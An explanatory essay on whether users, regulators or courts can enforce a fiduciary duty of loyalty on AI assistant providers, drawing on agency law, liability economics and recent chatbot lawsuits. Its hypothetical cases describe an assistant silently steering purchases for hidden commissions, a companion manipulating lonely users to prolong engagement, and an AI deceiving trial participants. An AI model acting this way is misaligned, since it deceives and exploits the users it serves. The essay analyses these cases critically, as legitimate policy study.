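# Can Private Lawsuits Enforce a Duty of Loyalty on AI Assistants?

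## What a duty of loyalty would require, and who could enforce it

A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to act in another person's interests and not to profit at that person's expense through a conflict of interest. Lawyers owe it to their clients, and trustees owe it to the people whose property they manage. A fiduciary is anyone who owes this duty because someone has entrusted them with power or discretion. Several scholars and lawmakers now want to extend the duty to AI assistants, software that answers questions, shops, books travel or serves as a companion. Nobody can sue software, so the duty would fall on the provider, the company that develops or deploys the assistant.

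The proposal responds to a worry that what earns money for the provider may harm the user. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), an August policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), gives the example of Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced in May 2026. The assistant uses a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and buy them. Amazon has a reason to favour its advertising partners, and it does not tell users how the assistant weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. The example shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer users, but not that it does so. Whoever enforces the duty would have to show that Amazon actually steers them.

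### The secret commission

The duty is easiest to see in agency law, which covers people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals) and under their control. (The industry calls much of its software "AI agents", but here "agent" means a person and "assistant" means the software.) *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) retells an episode from 1926, when a law professor named Warren Seavey made an offer on a house in Lincoln, Nebraska. The owner had told the estate agent that she would accept $500 less than Seavey offered. The estate agent took Seavey's money, gave her the lower sum and kept the $500. This was disloyal whether he worked for the owner, whose money he kept, or for Seavey, who wasn't told he could have paid less.

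In DeMott's other example, a jockey breaches the duty of loyalty even though nobody seems to lose. A racehorse owner pays the jockey $500 to ride. A gambler who has bet on the horse secretly promises the jockey $5,000 for a win, and the horse wins. The owner may have wanted to spare the horse for later races, and the side payment could change how the jockey understood the owner's instructions. Only the principal can judge what serves the principal's interests, so an agent may keep a side payment if the principal agrees to it after full disclosure. Blanket consent to future disloyalty does not count.

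Software can do what the estate agent did. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant for an item costing less than $500. The assistant finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. Companies that deploy a language model routinely add hidden instructions to whatever the user types, and developers train models to rank those instructions above the user's. A provider could include a preference for certain sellers in those hidden instructions. The user would see a purchase within budget and have no reason to complain. Similar commissions already exist. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives 20% for driving sales. Taking a commission is compatible with loyalty if users know about it and agree.

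The steering case, one of two hypothetical cases used from here on, is a scaled-up version of Riedl and Desai's example. A shopping assistant leads 10 million buyers to overpay by $25 each, and its provider earns a hidden $15 commission on each sale. Together the buyers lose $250 million and the provider gains $150 million. If the sellers pay the commission out of the inflated price, they keep the other $100 million.

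### Loyalty, care, honesty and manipulation

An assistant might also miss the $425 offer because it misread a web page. That would be a failure of care, the duty to act with competence and diligence. DeMott places care among an agent's duties of performance, apart from loyalty, and notes that disloyalty allows a wider range of remedies. The distinction depends on why the agent acted. Kolt (2026) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that harm from human agents often comes from a bad motive, while harm from AI systems often comes from a lack of competence. The user can end up paying $450 in either case, and the receipt won't show the reason.

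The assistant could be honest without being loyal. It could truthfully report that the item has every feature the user asked for and costs less than the limit. Riedl and Desai point out that developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that the assistant in their example appears to meet all three standards while depriving the user of a better price. A loyal agent has to disclose the conflict without being asked, because a fiduciary's silence can be a breach of duty even when the same silence between strangers would be unremarkable.

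A conflict of interest is harder to see when a provider profits from a user's attention than when a seller pays a commission. In the dependence case, the other recurring example, there is no commission. A provider builds a companion assistant to prolong use, the assistant deepens a lonely user's isolation, and depression follows a year later. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, nevertheless finds a conflict of interest wherever a provider profits from engagement and also controls the features that shape the assistant's replies. The conflict depends on the measure the provider optimises. Training an assistant on retention or revenue creates a conflict, but training it on signals of real benefit to users does not. User satisfaction falls in between because it is an imperfect proxy for welfare. Relying on it is at first a problem of care, but it becomes disloyal if the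 provider knows that the measure misleads and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement.

Models tend to affirm their users' views, whatever the provider's business model, because the human raters who help train them reward affirmation. A transcript full of flattery is therefore weak evidence of disloyalty. Evidence that the provider understood the problem and left it in place because it helped usage figures would be much stronger.

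Some influence is legitimate even when the provider profits from it. An assistant that recommends a sponsored product, labels it as sponsored and gives accurate reasons leaves the decision with the user. Influence becomes manipulation when it bypasses the user's judgement by means the user cannot see or would reject if they saw them. Examples include praise tuned to keep someone talking, or a show of hurt when they try to leave. Lange describes a slower form, in which replies optimised for engagement shift what users want toward things the system can easily supply, even though each reply looks helpful by itself. The line is hard to draw for AI companions, because the same warmth may help one lonely person and hold another back.

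Manipulation and disloyalty overlap, but either can occur without the other. An app that exaggerates health risks to scare its user into quitting smoking is manipulative, though it may have no interest of its own to serve. An assistant can also be disloyal without influencing the user's thinking, for example by silently buying the more expensive item.

### What the HAI brief would require

Genasci Smith and colleagues turn the general duty into four obligations for providers:

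- Disclose any commercial tie, such as a referral fee or a revenue share, that could affect the assistant's decisions.
- Do not steer users toward the provider's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- Use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's express consent before high-stakes actions, or actions in sensitive fields such as financial services.

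The brief lists disclosure first but does not rely on it. A notice protects only people who have the time and skill to weigh it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. Users also never see the options that an assistant passed over. The brief therefore adds a conduct rule against steering, which a provider in the steering case would breach even if it announced its commissions in a footnote.

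The limit on data use rests on the reasoning in the jockey example. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not the client loses anything. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same principle to a shopping service that gathers competitive intelligence from the purchases it makes for users. The consent requirement is deliberately narrow because an assistant that asked permission at every step would be of little use.

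The proposal as a whole is also narrow. It covers an assistant only while it acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within the scope of that delegation. It is modeled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a federal statute that makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The proposal would start with sectors that the government already regulates, such as healthcare and finance. The steering case fits the four obligations well, although a general shopping assistant might not be covered at first. The dependence case fits less easily because it is unclear what authority a user has delegated to a companion that chats but doesn't buy or sign anything.

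### Whether the duty already exists

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose these obligations under existing law. The assistant cannot be the user's agent, because the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. The provider probably isn't the user's agent either, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly. A user can tell a shopping assistant what to buy but cannot tell the company how to train it or which commissions to refuse. On their view, agency law is a template for the duty, but imposing the duty would take legislation or regulation. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act is one attempt.

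Other scholars use agency law differently. Desai and Riedl apply it "only by analogy", as a specification of what engineers should build, and propose adding loyalty to the values that developers train into models. They warn against treating software as a legal agent, because companies could then blame the software. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Kolt likewise uses agency law to identify problems and leaves aside whether it applies directly, though he notes that the question is less settled than it looks. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the American rules, calls programs instruments of their users "at present", and scholars have argued both for and against that position. This dispute is about the legal status of software, but a user's lawsuit against a company would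 depend on the status of the company.

The argument from control is incomplete, because a provider could fail the test for an agent and still be a fiduciary of another kind. DeMott observes that trustees owe fiduciary duties to beneficiaries who do not control them, and that company directors are in a similar position toward shareholders.

Lange takes this route and concludes that many providers already stand in a fiduciary relation to their users. Some relationships, such as a trustee's with a beneficiary, are always fiduciary. Others become fiduciary on their facts, when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. Lange argues that a provider gives that undertaking through design, by building an assistant that expresses attentiveness and concern and so invites reliance. The undertaking can bind the provider even where the contract, such as an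 app's terms of service, disclaims it. Its strength depends on what the assistant is for, how much it invites users to confide and how long it encourages them to stay. A companion easily qualifies, as does a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details, but a shopping tool used once may not.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, also starts from the human-like design that presents software as an adviser, but says that no duty of loyalty exists now and treats it as something to create. Erickson answers the standard objection that a tool such as a hammer owes no one loyalty by placing the duty on the companies that make and deploy the assistant. Erickson also rejects the standard objection that loyalty would make assistants paternalistic, since a fiduciary adviser could warn a user about vaping and still answer questions about it.

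The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) shows how a court may receive the argument from design. Customers had bought cars on credit that the dealers arranged, and the lenders had paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about. The customers argued that the dealers owed them a duty of loyalty. The court disagreed, because a dealer was obviously pursuing its own sale and an offer to find the best finance deal was not a promise to act selflessly. One customer, Mr Johnson, still recovered the commission with interest, because a consumer credit statute allowed the court to find his relationship with the lender unfair. The commission was 55% of the total charge for his credit, and the paperwork had hidden a commercial tie between the dealer and the lender.

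A provider in the steering case would cite *Hopcraft* to argue that shoppers know companies want to make sales. The comparison is imperfect because the car dealers could not commit their customers to a contract, whereas an assistant with a stored payment card can spend its user's money. The assistant also looks more like the buyer's helper than a car dealer does. British decisions also do not bind American courts. Still, the result supports the view in the HAI paper that legislation is the safer foundation. Lange offers his philosophical argument as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, not as a basis for individual legal remedies, so a user who relied on it in an American court would be asking the judge to take a new step.

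Lange reports three objections that the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in 2019 to a broader plan to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries": the platforms' conflicts of interest are structural, enforcement at such a scale is hard, and the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures. Lange responds by confining the duty to assistants that people use over long periods. That covers fewer companies, but a single popular assistant can have millions of such users, so the duty would still be hard to enforce.

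### Diffuse, delayed and hard to prove

In the steering case, the harm is diffuse, large in total but trivial to each buyer. A $25 loss isn't worth hiring a lawyer over. Most buyers would never learn of the loss, because the assistant showed them one offer and the price seemed fair. A buyer who did suspect something would have to find out what else was on sale at the time and why the assistant didn't choose it. Records of thousands of purchases might show that the assistant chose the more expensive seller whenever that seller paid a commission, but the provider holds those records.

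In the dependence case, by contrast, one person suffers a serious loss, but that loss is hard to connect to the assistant. The illness comes a year after the design choice, and other events in that year may have contributed. Loneliness may have both drawn the user to the companion and caused the depression, which might then have come anyway. Every message may look harmless on its own. Lange notes that a user who reads one exchange at a time has little chance of noticing a drift over months, while the provider can see it in data from many users. In a lawsuit, though, those data might show that heavy users fare worse on average without showing that this user would otherwise have stayed well.

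Fiduciary law offers the lonely user some help, because a breach of loyalty does not require harm. A trustee who puts trust money into her own venture is in breach even if the venture succeeds. The user could in principle prove disloyalty by showing only that the provider had a conflict of interest, and would have to prove what caused the depression only when seeking compensation.

### Who could enforce the duty

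In the United States, users, federal agencies and state attorneys general could each enforce a duty of loyalty. Users could sue under existing law or under a new statute with a private right of action, a provision that lets injured people bring their own cases. The main federal enforcer would be the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases in 2024 mostly targeted exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for an "AI lawyer", and that the agency has yet to show how it would treat a disloyal assistant. State attorneys general, the chief law officers of their states, can sue companies on the public's behalf.

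Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits alone would fail to produce "systemic accountability", even if Congress gave users a private right of action, because breaches of loyalty are by design invisible to the user and typically cause only minor individual losses. They make this argument in a few sentences and do not test it against particular remedies or procedures. Both reasons fit the steering case closely. In the dependence case, the individual loss is serious, and a private suit would more likely fail for lack of proof.

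## How the threat of liability is supposed to deter

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would work, because a company can ignore a duty if the people it harms rarely sue. Economists have studied that problem for decades, mostly for accidents. They treat liability as a price on harm. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than paying, and the government doesn't have to tell the company how.

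The Harvard economist Steven Shavell developed much of this theory. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) starts with an injurer who can reduce the risk of an accident by spending money on care. Let x be the spending, q(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm if one happens. Society's total cost is x + q(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Its expected cost is then also x + q(x)h, so the level of care that minimizes the injurer's cost also minimizes society's.

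Suppose a provider faces a 10% chance of a software error that would cost users $50 million, and $2 million of testing would cut the chance to 2%. Testing would reduce expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. A strictly liable provider would pay for the testing because it would save $4 million in expected damages.

Negligence law can produce the same result, though the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. If the court sets the standard at the best level of x, the injurer will meet it, because otherwise it would have to pay for the whole loss. Under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also work out the right level of care and observe what the injurer did. The negligence standard therefore cannot cover precautions that a court cannot observe, and a provider's choice of what to reward in training could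 easily be one of them.

These results assume that the injurer pays whenever it should. In practice there is only some chance, the enforcement probability p, that anyone will discover a breach, sue over it and prove it. The injurer's expected cost falls to x + p·q(x)h, so it spends too little on care. If p is 5%, the testing programme saves the provider $200,000 in expected damages but still costs $2 million, so the provider will not pay for it.

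### Suits or rules: Shavell's four determinants

A government that doubts the threat of lawsuits will deter companies can set rules in advance and punish violations, even if nobody has been hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which approach works better: what private parties know about the risk compared with the government, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

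Liability lets the company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage if it understands the risk better than officials do, since poorly informed officials will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. Providers know more than any agency about how their assistants behave. But in the steering case, an official can write a rule against hidden commissions without knowing anything about machine learning. The provider's expertise is more useful in the dependence case, because the provider holds the data that might show which users a companion helps and which it isolates. A fixed rule, such as a daily time limit, would miss some vulnerable users and annoy many users who don't need it.

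An injurer's ability to pay limits the threat of a lawsuit, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A company with $30 million has little more financial reason to avoid causing $300 million of harm than to avoid causing $30 million. A large provider could pay the $250 million that buyers lose in the steering case, and could certainly compensate one user for a depressive illness. This determinant therefore favours lawsuits in both cases, although a start-up might need insurance.

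The chance of escaping suit, however, weakens deterrence. Weber and Faure (2015), in *Dispersed losses in tort law. An economic analysis*, question whether a rational victim would sue alone over a small, widespread harm. The buyers in the steering case, with $25 each at stake, suffered that kind of harm. Larger losses might not solve the problem. Public Citizen reports an analysis by the law professor Keith Hylton of what happens without class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Even when claims are worth more than they cost to bring, he finds, the chance that any one victim sues falls toward zero as the number of victims grows, because each has a reason to leave the work to someone else.

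In the dependence case, the provider could escape because the user never suspects the companion or cannot prove that it caused the illness.

Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, because inspectors must check companies even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts can therefore look more closely at each case. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* likewise favours lawsuits for very rare events, since writing and enforcing a regulation is slow and expensive. That reasoning applies to the dependence case if few companion users become seriously ill, though expert evidence would use up some of the saving. It fails in the steering case, where handling 10 million separate claims at even $100 each would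 cost $1 billion, four times what the buyers lost. The saving also depends on somebody noticing the harm, and an overpriced purchase is harder to notice than an accident.

| Determinant | Steering case | Dependence case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Slightly favours suits | Favours suits |
| Ability to pay | Favours suits if the provider is large | Favours suits |
| Chance of escaping suit | Strongly favours regulation | Favours regulation |
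| Administrative cost | Favours regulation unless courts group the claims | Slightly favours suits |

The scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a provider's ability to pay $250 million has no deterrent effect if no buyer ever sues. In the steering case, the chance that the provider escapes liability probably outweighs the other factors. The dependence case is closer, and much depends on whether users can prove what made them ill.

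Shavell thought the law in 1984 broadly followed this logic. It left ordinary torts (civil wrongs such as careless driving) mainly to lawsuits and heavily regulated serious hazards to health and the environment. The steering case looks more like pollution than a car crash, because one source does a little damage to a great many people.

### The provider's calculation

Shavell's accident model needs one change before it fits disloyalty. A careless company saves the cost of a precaution, but a disloyal provider earns money from the breach itself. If it cares only about profit, it will stay loyal when

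p × award ≥ gain.

The left-hand side is the expected liability, which is the enforcement probability p multiplied by the amount the provider would have to pay. In the steering case, the provider gains $150 million. Compensatory damages, which repay victims for what they lost, would come to $250 million if every buyer recovered in full. At p = 5%, the expected liability is $12.5 million, so the provider still expects to profit by $137.5 million from being disloyal.

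Compensation alone deters this provider only if p exceeds 60%, which is $150 million divided by $250 million. That threshold is hard to reach because p is the product of three chances. The assumed 5% would follow, for example, from a 20% chance that someone discovers the steering, a 50% chance that a discovery leads to a suit and a 50% chance that the suit succeeds. Even if discovery were certain, p would rise only to 25%. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 84% for p to reach 60%.

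The threshold also depends on how the sellers and the provider divide the overcharge. In the steering case, sellers keep $10 of each $25 overcharge after paying the provider's commission. If they raised the commission to the full $25, the provider would gain $250 million, and compensation would deter it only if enforcement were certain.

Delay weakens the threat further. Suppose the provider collects its commissions now, pays damages five years later and discounts future money at 10% a year. The threshold then rises from 60% to about 97%, unless the court adds interest.

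Bad publicity adds to the deterrent, and it requires only that someone discover the disloyalty, not that a suit succeed. But with a 20% chance of discovery, the scandal would have to cost the provider nearly $690 million in lost business to make up the missing $137.5 million. A provider that dominates its market might not lose that much.

In the dependence case, the provider earns a little more from each of many users who stay longer, while a few users become seriously ill. Suppose that the design brings in $50 million a year and that 100 users a year suffer harm worth $1 million each. Compensation would deter the provider only if p exceeded 50%. At 5%, its expected liability would be $5 million, a tenth of the gain. Each victim's claim is worth far more than in the steering case, but occasional large awards would still leave the design profitable.

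### Multiplying the award

If only one breach in twenty leads to payment, a court could make that payment twenty times as large. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, and Polinsky and Shavell gave it its standard modern form in *Punitive Damages* (1998). They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which are sums added on top of compensation, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

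The total award should equal the harm, h, multiplied by 1/p, so that the expected liability, p × (h/p), equals h. In the steering case, 1/p is 20, so the award grows from $250 million to $5 billion, or $500 for each buyer who lost $25. The provider then expects to pay $250 million for a gain of $150 million and has no reason to steer. An award of $3 billion would just cancel the provider's own gain, but it would no longer deter steering if the sellers raised their commission. The full multiplier avoids this problem because it removes everything that the provider and the sellers could share.

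A court would have to know p to use the formula, and p is hardest to estimate where it matters most, because undetected breaches can't be counted. If the court assumes p is 5% but it is actually 2%, the expected liability is $100 million and steering remains profitable. If p is actually 20%, the provider's expected liability is $1 billion. The large award might also raise p by attracting lawyers who would otherwise have ignored the case.

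Courts also make mistakes. An assistant may recommend a more expensive product because it is better, and a court may wrongly see a hidden motive. A 1% risk of a mistaken $5 billion judgment costs an honest provider an expected $50 million. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that such errors make litigation unpredictable and discourage companies from entering a market or innovating. They suggest that complying with safety standards set in advance should sometimes reduce a company's liability and sometimes remove it. A provider would then know beforehand how to limit its liability, although the benefit to users would depend on how good the standards were.

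The multiplier can also raise damages beyond what a small provider can pay, even if the provider could have paid for the original loss. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay $5 billion, so at p = 5% its expected liability is at most $50 million.

Suing is also expensive, and the simple multiplier ignores that expense. *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that damages equal to the harm are not the right benchmark once litigation costs are taken into account.

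American law does not follow the formula. Sharkey (2013) writes in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the US Supreme Court has "all but rejected" economic deterrence as a basis for punitive damages. Calandrillo (2012) defends the economic view and criticizes the Court's rough limit of ten times compensation. At that limit, the steering provider would owe $2.75 billion in total and expect to pay $137.5 million, slightly less than its gain.

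### The dispute over liability for AI

The current debate about AI liability is mostly about catastrophes, such as a model helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) say in the Lawfare article *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law has an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in preventing such catastrophes. They would probably choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one.

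Their reasons largely match Shavell's determinants. A victim has to connect her injury to a developer's conduct, but if a thief used an AI system to steal her bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved. Harm spread over many victims or several jurisdictions is hard to litigate. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Courts can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues nevertheless want to keep lawsuits alongside regulation. Courts can adapt to new facts case by case, an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, and a company that breaks a safety rule gives its victims strong evidence of negligence.

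The law professor Gabriel Weil gives liability the main role. Replying to the Lawfare article, Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers now impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability corrects this directly. Regulators can require established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no regulator can write rules that would ensure it. A developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to search for better precautions.

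Weil believes that only strict liability gives developers this incentive. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) illustrates the weakness of negligence with the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to examine AI developers just as narrowly, asking only whether they used well-established techniques. He also argues that liability can work while experts disagree about the size of the risks, because a court measures harm after it has happened, whereas regulation needs some agreement beforehand.

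To address the problem of bankruptcy, Weil proposes punishing near misses, since the wrongdoer would be unable to pay after an actual catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages. These damages charge the wrongdoer for a disaster that didn't happen, unlike Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, which charges it for breaches that escape suit.

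Dean Ball, who writes about technology policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that tort law is a good fit for AI. He credits much of America's software innovation to its relative freedom from tort suits, and he compares such suits to a casino in which a lucky few win large sums. He would rather let the parties divide the risk by contract. In his proposal for commercial users, AI systems would negotiate terms for each use, and the AI company would promise to cover certain losses in return for protection from tort claims. Ball still wants developers to bear some responsibility. He is unsure how much longer AI should keep software's customary protection, and he would consider a compromise that shields companies if they follow industry best practice. He would handle catastrophes separately, because he thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them.

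A reader of Ball's essay objected that bystanders sign no contract with the developer. If a negligent developer injures a bystander, somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer was better able to prevent it.

### From catastrophe to disloyalty

Weil's case for liability depends on the kind of harm. He accepts that a tax is better for climate change, where the harm is diffuse and nobody can trace an injury to a particular emission. He prefers liability for AI because he expects its harms to be "more concentrated and traceable". In *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), he concedes that lawsuits cannot realistically reach some harms, "especially those involving structural harms or highly attenuated causal chains". His examples are election interference and a developer whose published research leads competitors to rush and take less care.

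The harm from steering is as diffuse as the harm from pollution, but it is easier to trace if someone can get the records, because each overpayment has a date, an amount and a single provider behind it. So Weil's concession applies more to the size of the claims than to the connection between the breach and the loss. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) suggests how to deal with the size of the claims. In his model, liability deters less to the extent that injurers escape suit, but the best policy still uses liability in full and adds a tax only to make up the shortfall. By analogy, diffuse harm would be a reason to keep private suits and add public enforcement.

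The causal chain in the dependence case is shorter than in the cases Weil gives up on, because the provider's own product talked to the person who became ill. But the link is still much less direct than in a crash or a poisoning, and a court might attribute the illness to something else.

Weil's argument about knowledge is weak in the steering case. It assumes that nobody can specify the right precautions in advance, but the HAI brief states its rules on commissions and steering in a few lines. The argument is stronger for AI companions, where a regulator would struggle to say how much warmth is too much.

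Weil's remedy for near misses doesn't carry over well to disloyal assistants. An unsafe system may cause a smaller accident before it causes a catastrophe, and Weil admits that his method fails if such warnings are unlikely. A disloyal assistant can work exactly as its provider intended for years without causing anything that anyone would investigate. Weil also worries that plaintiffs in most AI cases could not prove the malice or recklessness that courts require for punitive damages, but these would be easier to prove against a provider that deliberately hid its commissions, once someone had found them.

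Bankruptcy also matters less, because ordinary compensation in the steering case is large, but a major company, at least, could pay it. Bankruptcy becomes a concern again only if a court multiplies the award to make up for a low p.

Unlike a catastrophe, which can injure strangers, disloyalty injures a company's own customers. Weil says that the market puts some pressure on companies that harm their users, because those users can leave, but that this pressure weakens when the harm is hard to detect or switching is difficult. Buyers who don't know they overpaid have no reason to leave. Users of an AI companion may be so attached to it that they find it hard to leave even if they suspect a problem.

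Contracts, which Ball prefers, should in principle work better here than for catastrophes, because the user and the provider already have a contract and no bystander is involved. But a user can't bargain over a commission she doesn't know about. Ball imagines that each customer could have an AI system review the terms, but that system would itself have to be loyal to the customer. He would also require developers to publish basic information about a model's training, reliability, security and test results. That information would not reveal a deal with a seller.

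The concern that liability will discourage innovation is weaker for disloyalty than for safety. Strict liability for accidents might discourage a useful product whose benefits reach people who never paid for it. A hidden commission, by contrast, moves money from buyers to the provider and the sellers. That money may help fund a free assistant, but a disclosed commission could do that too. There is still a risk that courts will punish honest recommendations by mistake.

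Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of negligence suits may discourage companies from investigating or documenting the risks of their products, because the documents could later help a plaintiff. The warning also applies to a duty of loyalty, since a companion provider could respond to one by never studying whether its product makes lonely users worse off. Users would then lack the best evidence of disloyalty, a record showing that the provider knew and did nothing, and p would fall further. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document such risks, but users' lawsuits would then depend on legislation.

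## The legal claims a user can bring

To sue over a breach, a user must choose a cause of action, a type of claim that courts recognise and that has its own list of things to prove. Existing suits against AI companies show which ones lawyers prefer. In the best known, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who killed himself at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, first under strict product liability and then under negligence, and adds a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. Gibson (2026), in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, lists their claims as product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter, wrongful death and encouragement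 of suicide.

Neither list includes breach of a duty of loyalty. A family that has lost a child can sue over the death without showing whose interests the chatbot served, so a loyalty claim would add an untested argument to a case that may not need it. The buyers in the steering case are in a weaker position because they lost only money, and tort law offers little remedy for that unless they can show disloyalty or deception.

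### Breach of fiduciary duty

Only a claim for breach of fiduciary duty directly addresses disloyalty. The user has to prove that the provider owed her the duty and that it acted under a conflict of interest without her informed consent. She has to prove a loss only if she wants compensation. In the steering case, the hidden commission would be the breach, and a buyer could prove it without working out what a loyal assistant would have paid. In the dependence case, the user could rely on evidence that the provider kept optimising for time spent after learning that this harmed lonely people.

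Both claims could fail at the first step, which is showing that the provider owes the user a duty of loyalty. The HAI brief doubts that providers owe this duty under existing law, while Lange thinks many of them already do. A provider would raise the issue early, in a motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a valid claim. A buyer could allege that she gave the assistant her payment card and the authority to spend, and the companion user could allege that the product encouraged months of personal disclosures. If the judge decided that the relationship was not fiduciary, the claim would end before the provider had to hand over any records.

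One suit was close to a disloyalty claim in substance. Batt (2026), in *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis*, describes a complaint that accused Perplexity, Meta and Google of disclosing people's chatbot transcripts to help target advertising. A lawyer who did that with a client's confidences would plainly breach the duty of loyalty. The plaintiff voluntarily dropped the case, so it did not clarify the law.

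### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, the user must prove that the provider owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. She doesn't have to prove a bad motive, and proving one is not enough. Negligence fits the steering case badly because the provider acted intentionally. Courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, with exceptions such as bad professional advice.

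The dependence case fits better. The provider designed the companion, offered it to this user and could foresee that some lonely people would come to depend on it. That makes a duty of care easier to establish than in a suit by a stranger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers one such suit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A companion provider would find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the harm to its own user, especially if its usage data showed that she was withdrawing from other people. But many American courts restrict negligence claims for emotional harm without physical injury, so depression alone makes a weaker case than a suicide.

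Under strict product liability, the user must instead show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. Some states consider a design defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, while others require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

The second test may be hard to apply to language models. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no programmer wrote the harmful reply. It cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. The problem is smaller in the dependence case, because the user can object to the decision to train the companion on retention without explaining any single message. The alternative design is the same companion trained on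 something else.

A failure-to-warn claim requires proof that the provider knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn of it adequately, and that a warning would have made a difference. A provider might defeat this claim by warning users that heavy use may deepen isolation, though it would still profit from that use.

Product liability therefore covers dangerous AI companions whether or not they are disloyal. A provider could be liable for isolating its users by accident, but would not be liable for exploiting them without making anyone ill. The steering case involves no danger, and product liability, like negligence, generally excludes purely financial loss.

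### Whether a chatbot is a product

AI companies respond that product liability doesn't apply to chatbots because they are services. The leading ruling came from a Florida federal court in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her son died by suicide. According to the National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product because her allegations focused on specific design features. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that the ruling covers defects in the app's design but not the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

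Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads the decision more cautiously, as allowing the claims to proceed but leaving the product question open. The readings are closer than they look, because the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and decided only that the claims were good enough to continue. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal immediately, and the case later settled before any decision on the merits. *Garcia* is an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts may follow or ignore it.

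Courts have divided in the same way over social media. In 2023 a California state court dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product. That year a federal court in California considered each disputed feature separately and allowed some claims to continue. The federal court's approach suits the dependence case because the user could challenge a single feature, such as a message that pleads with her to stay.

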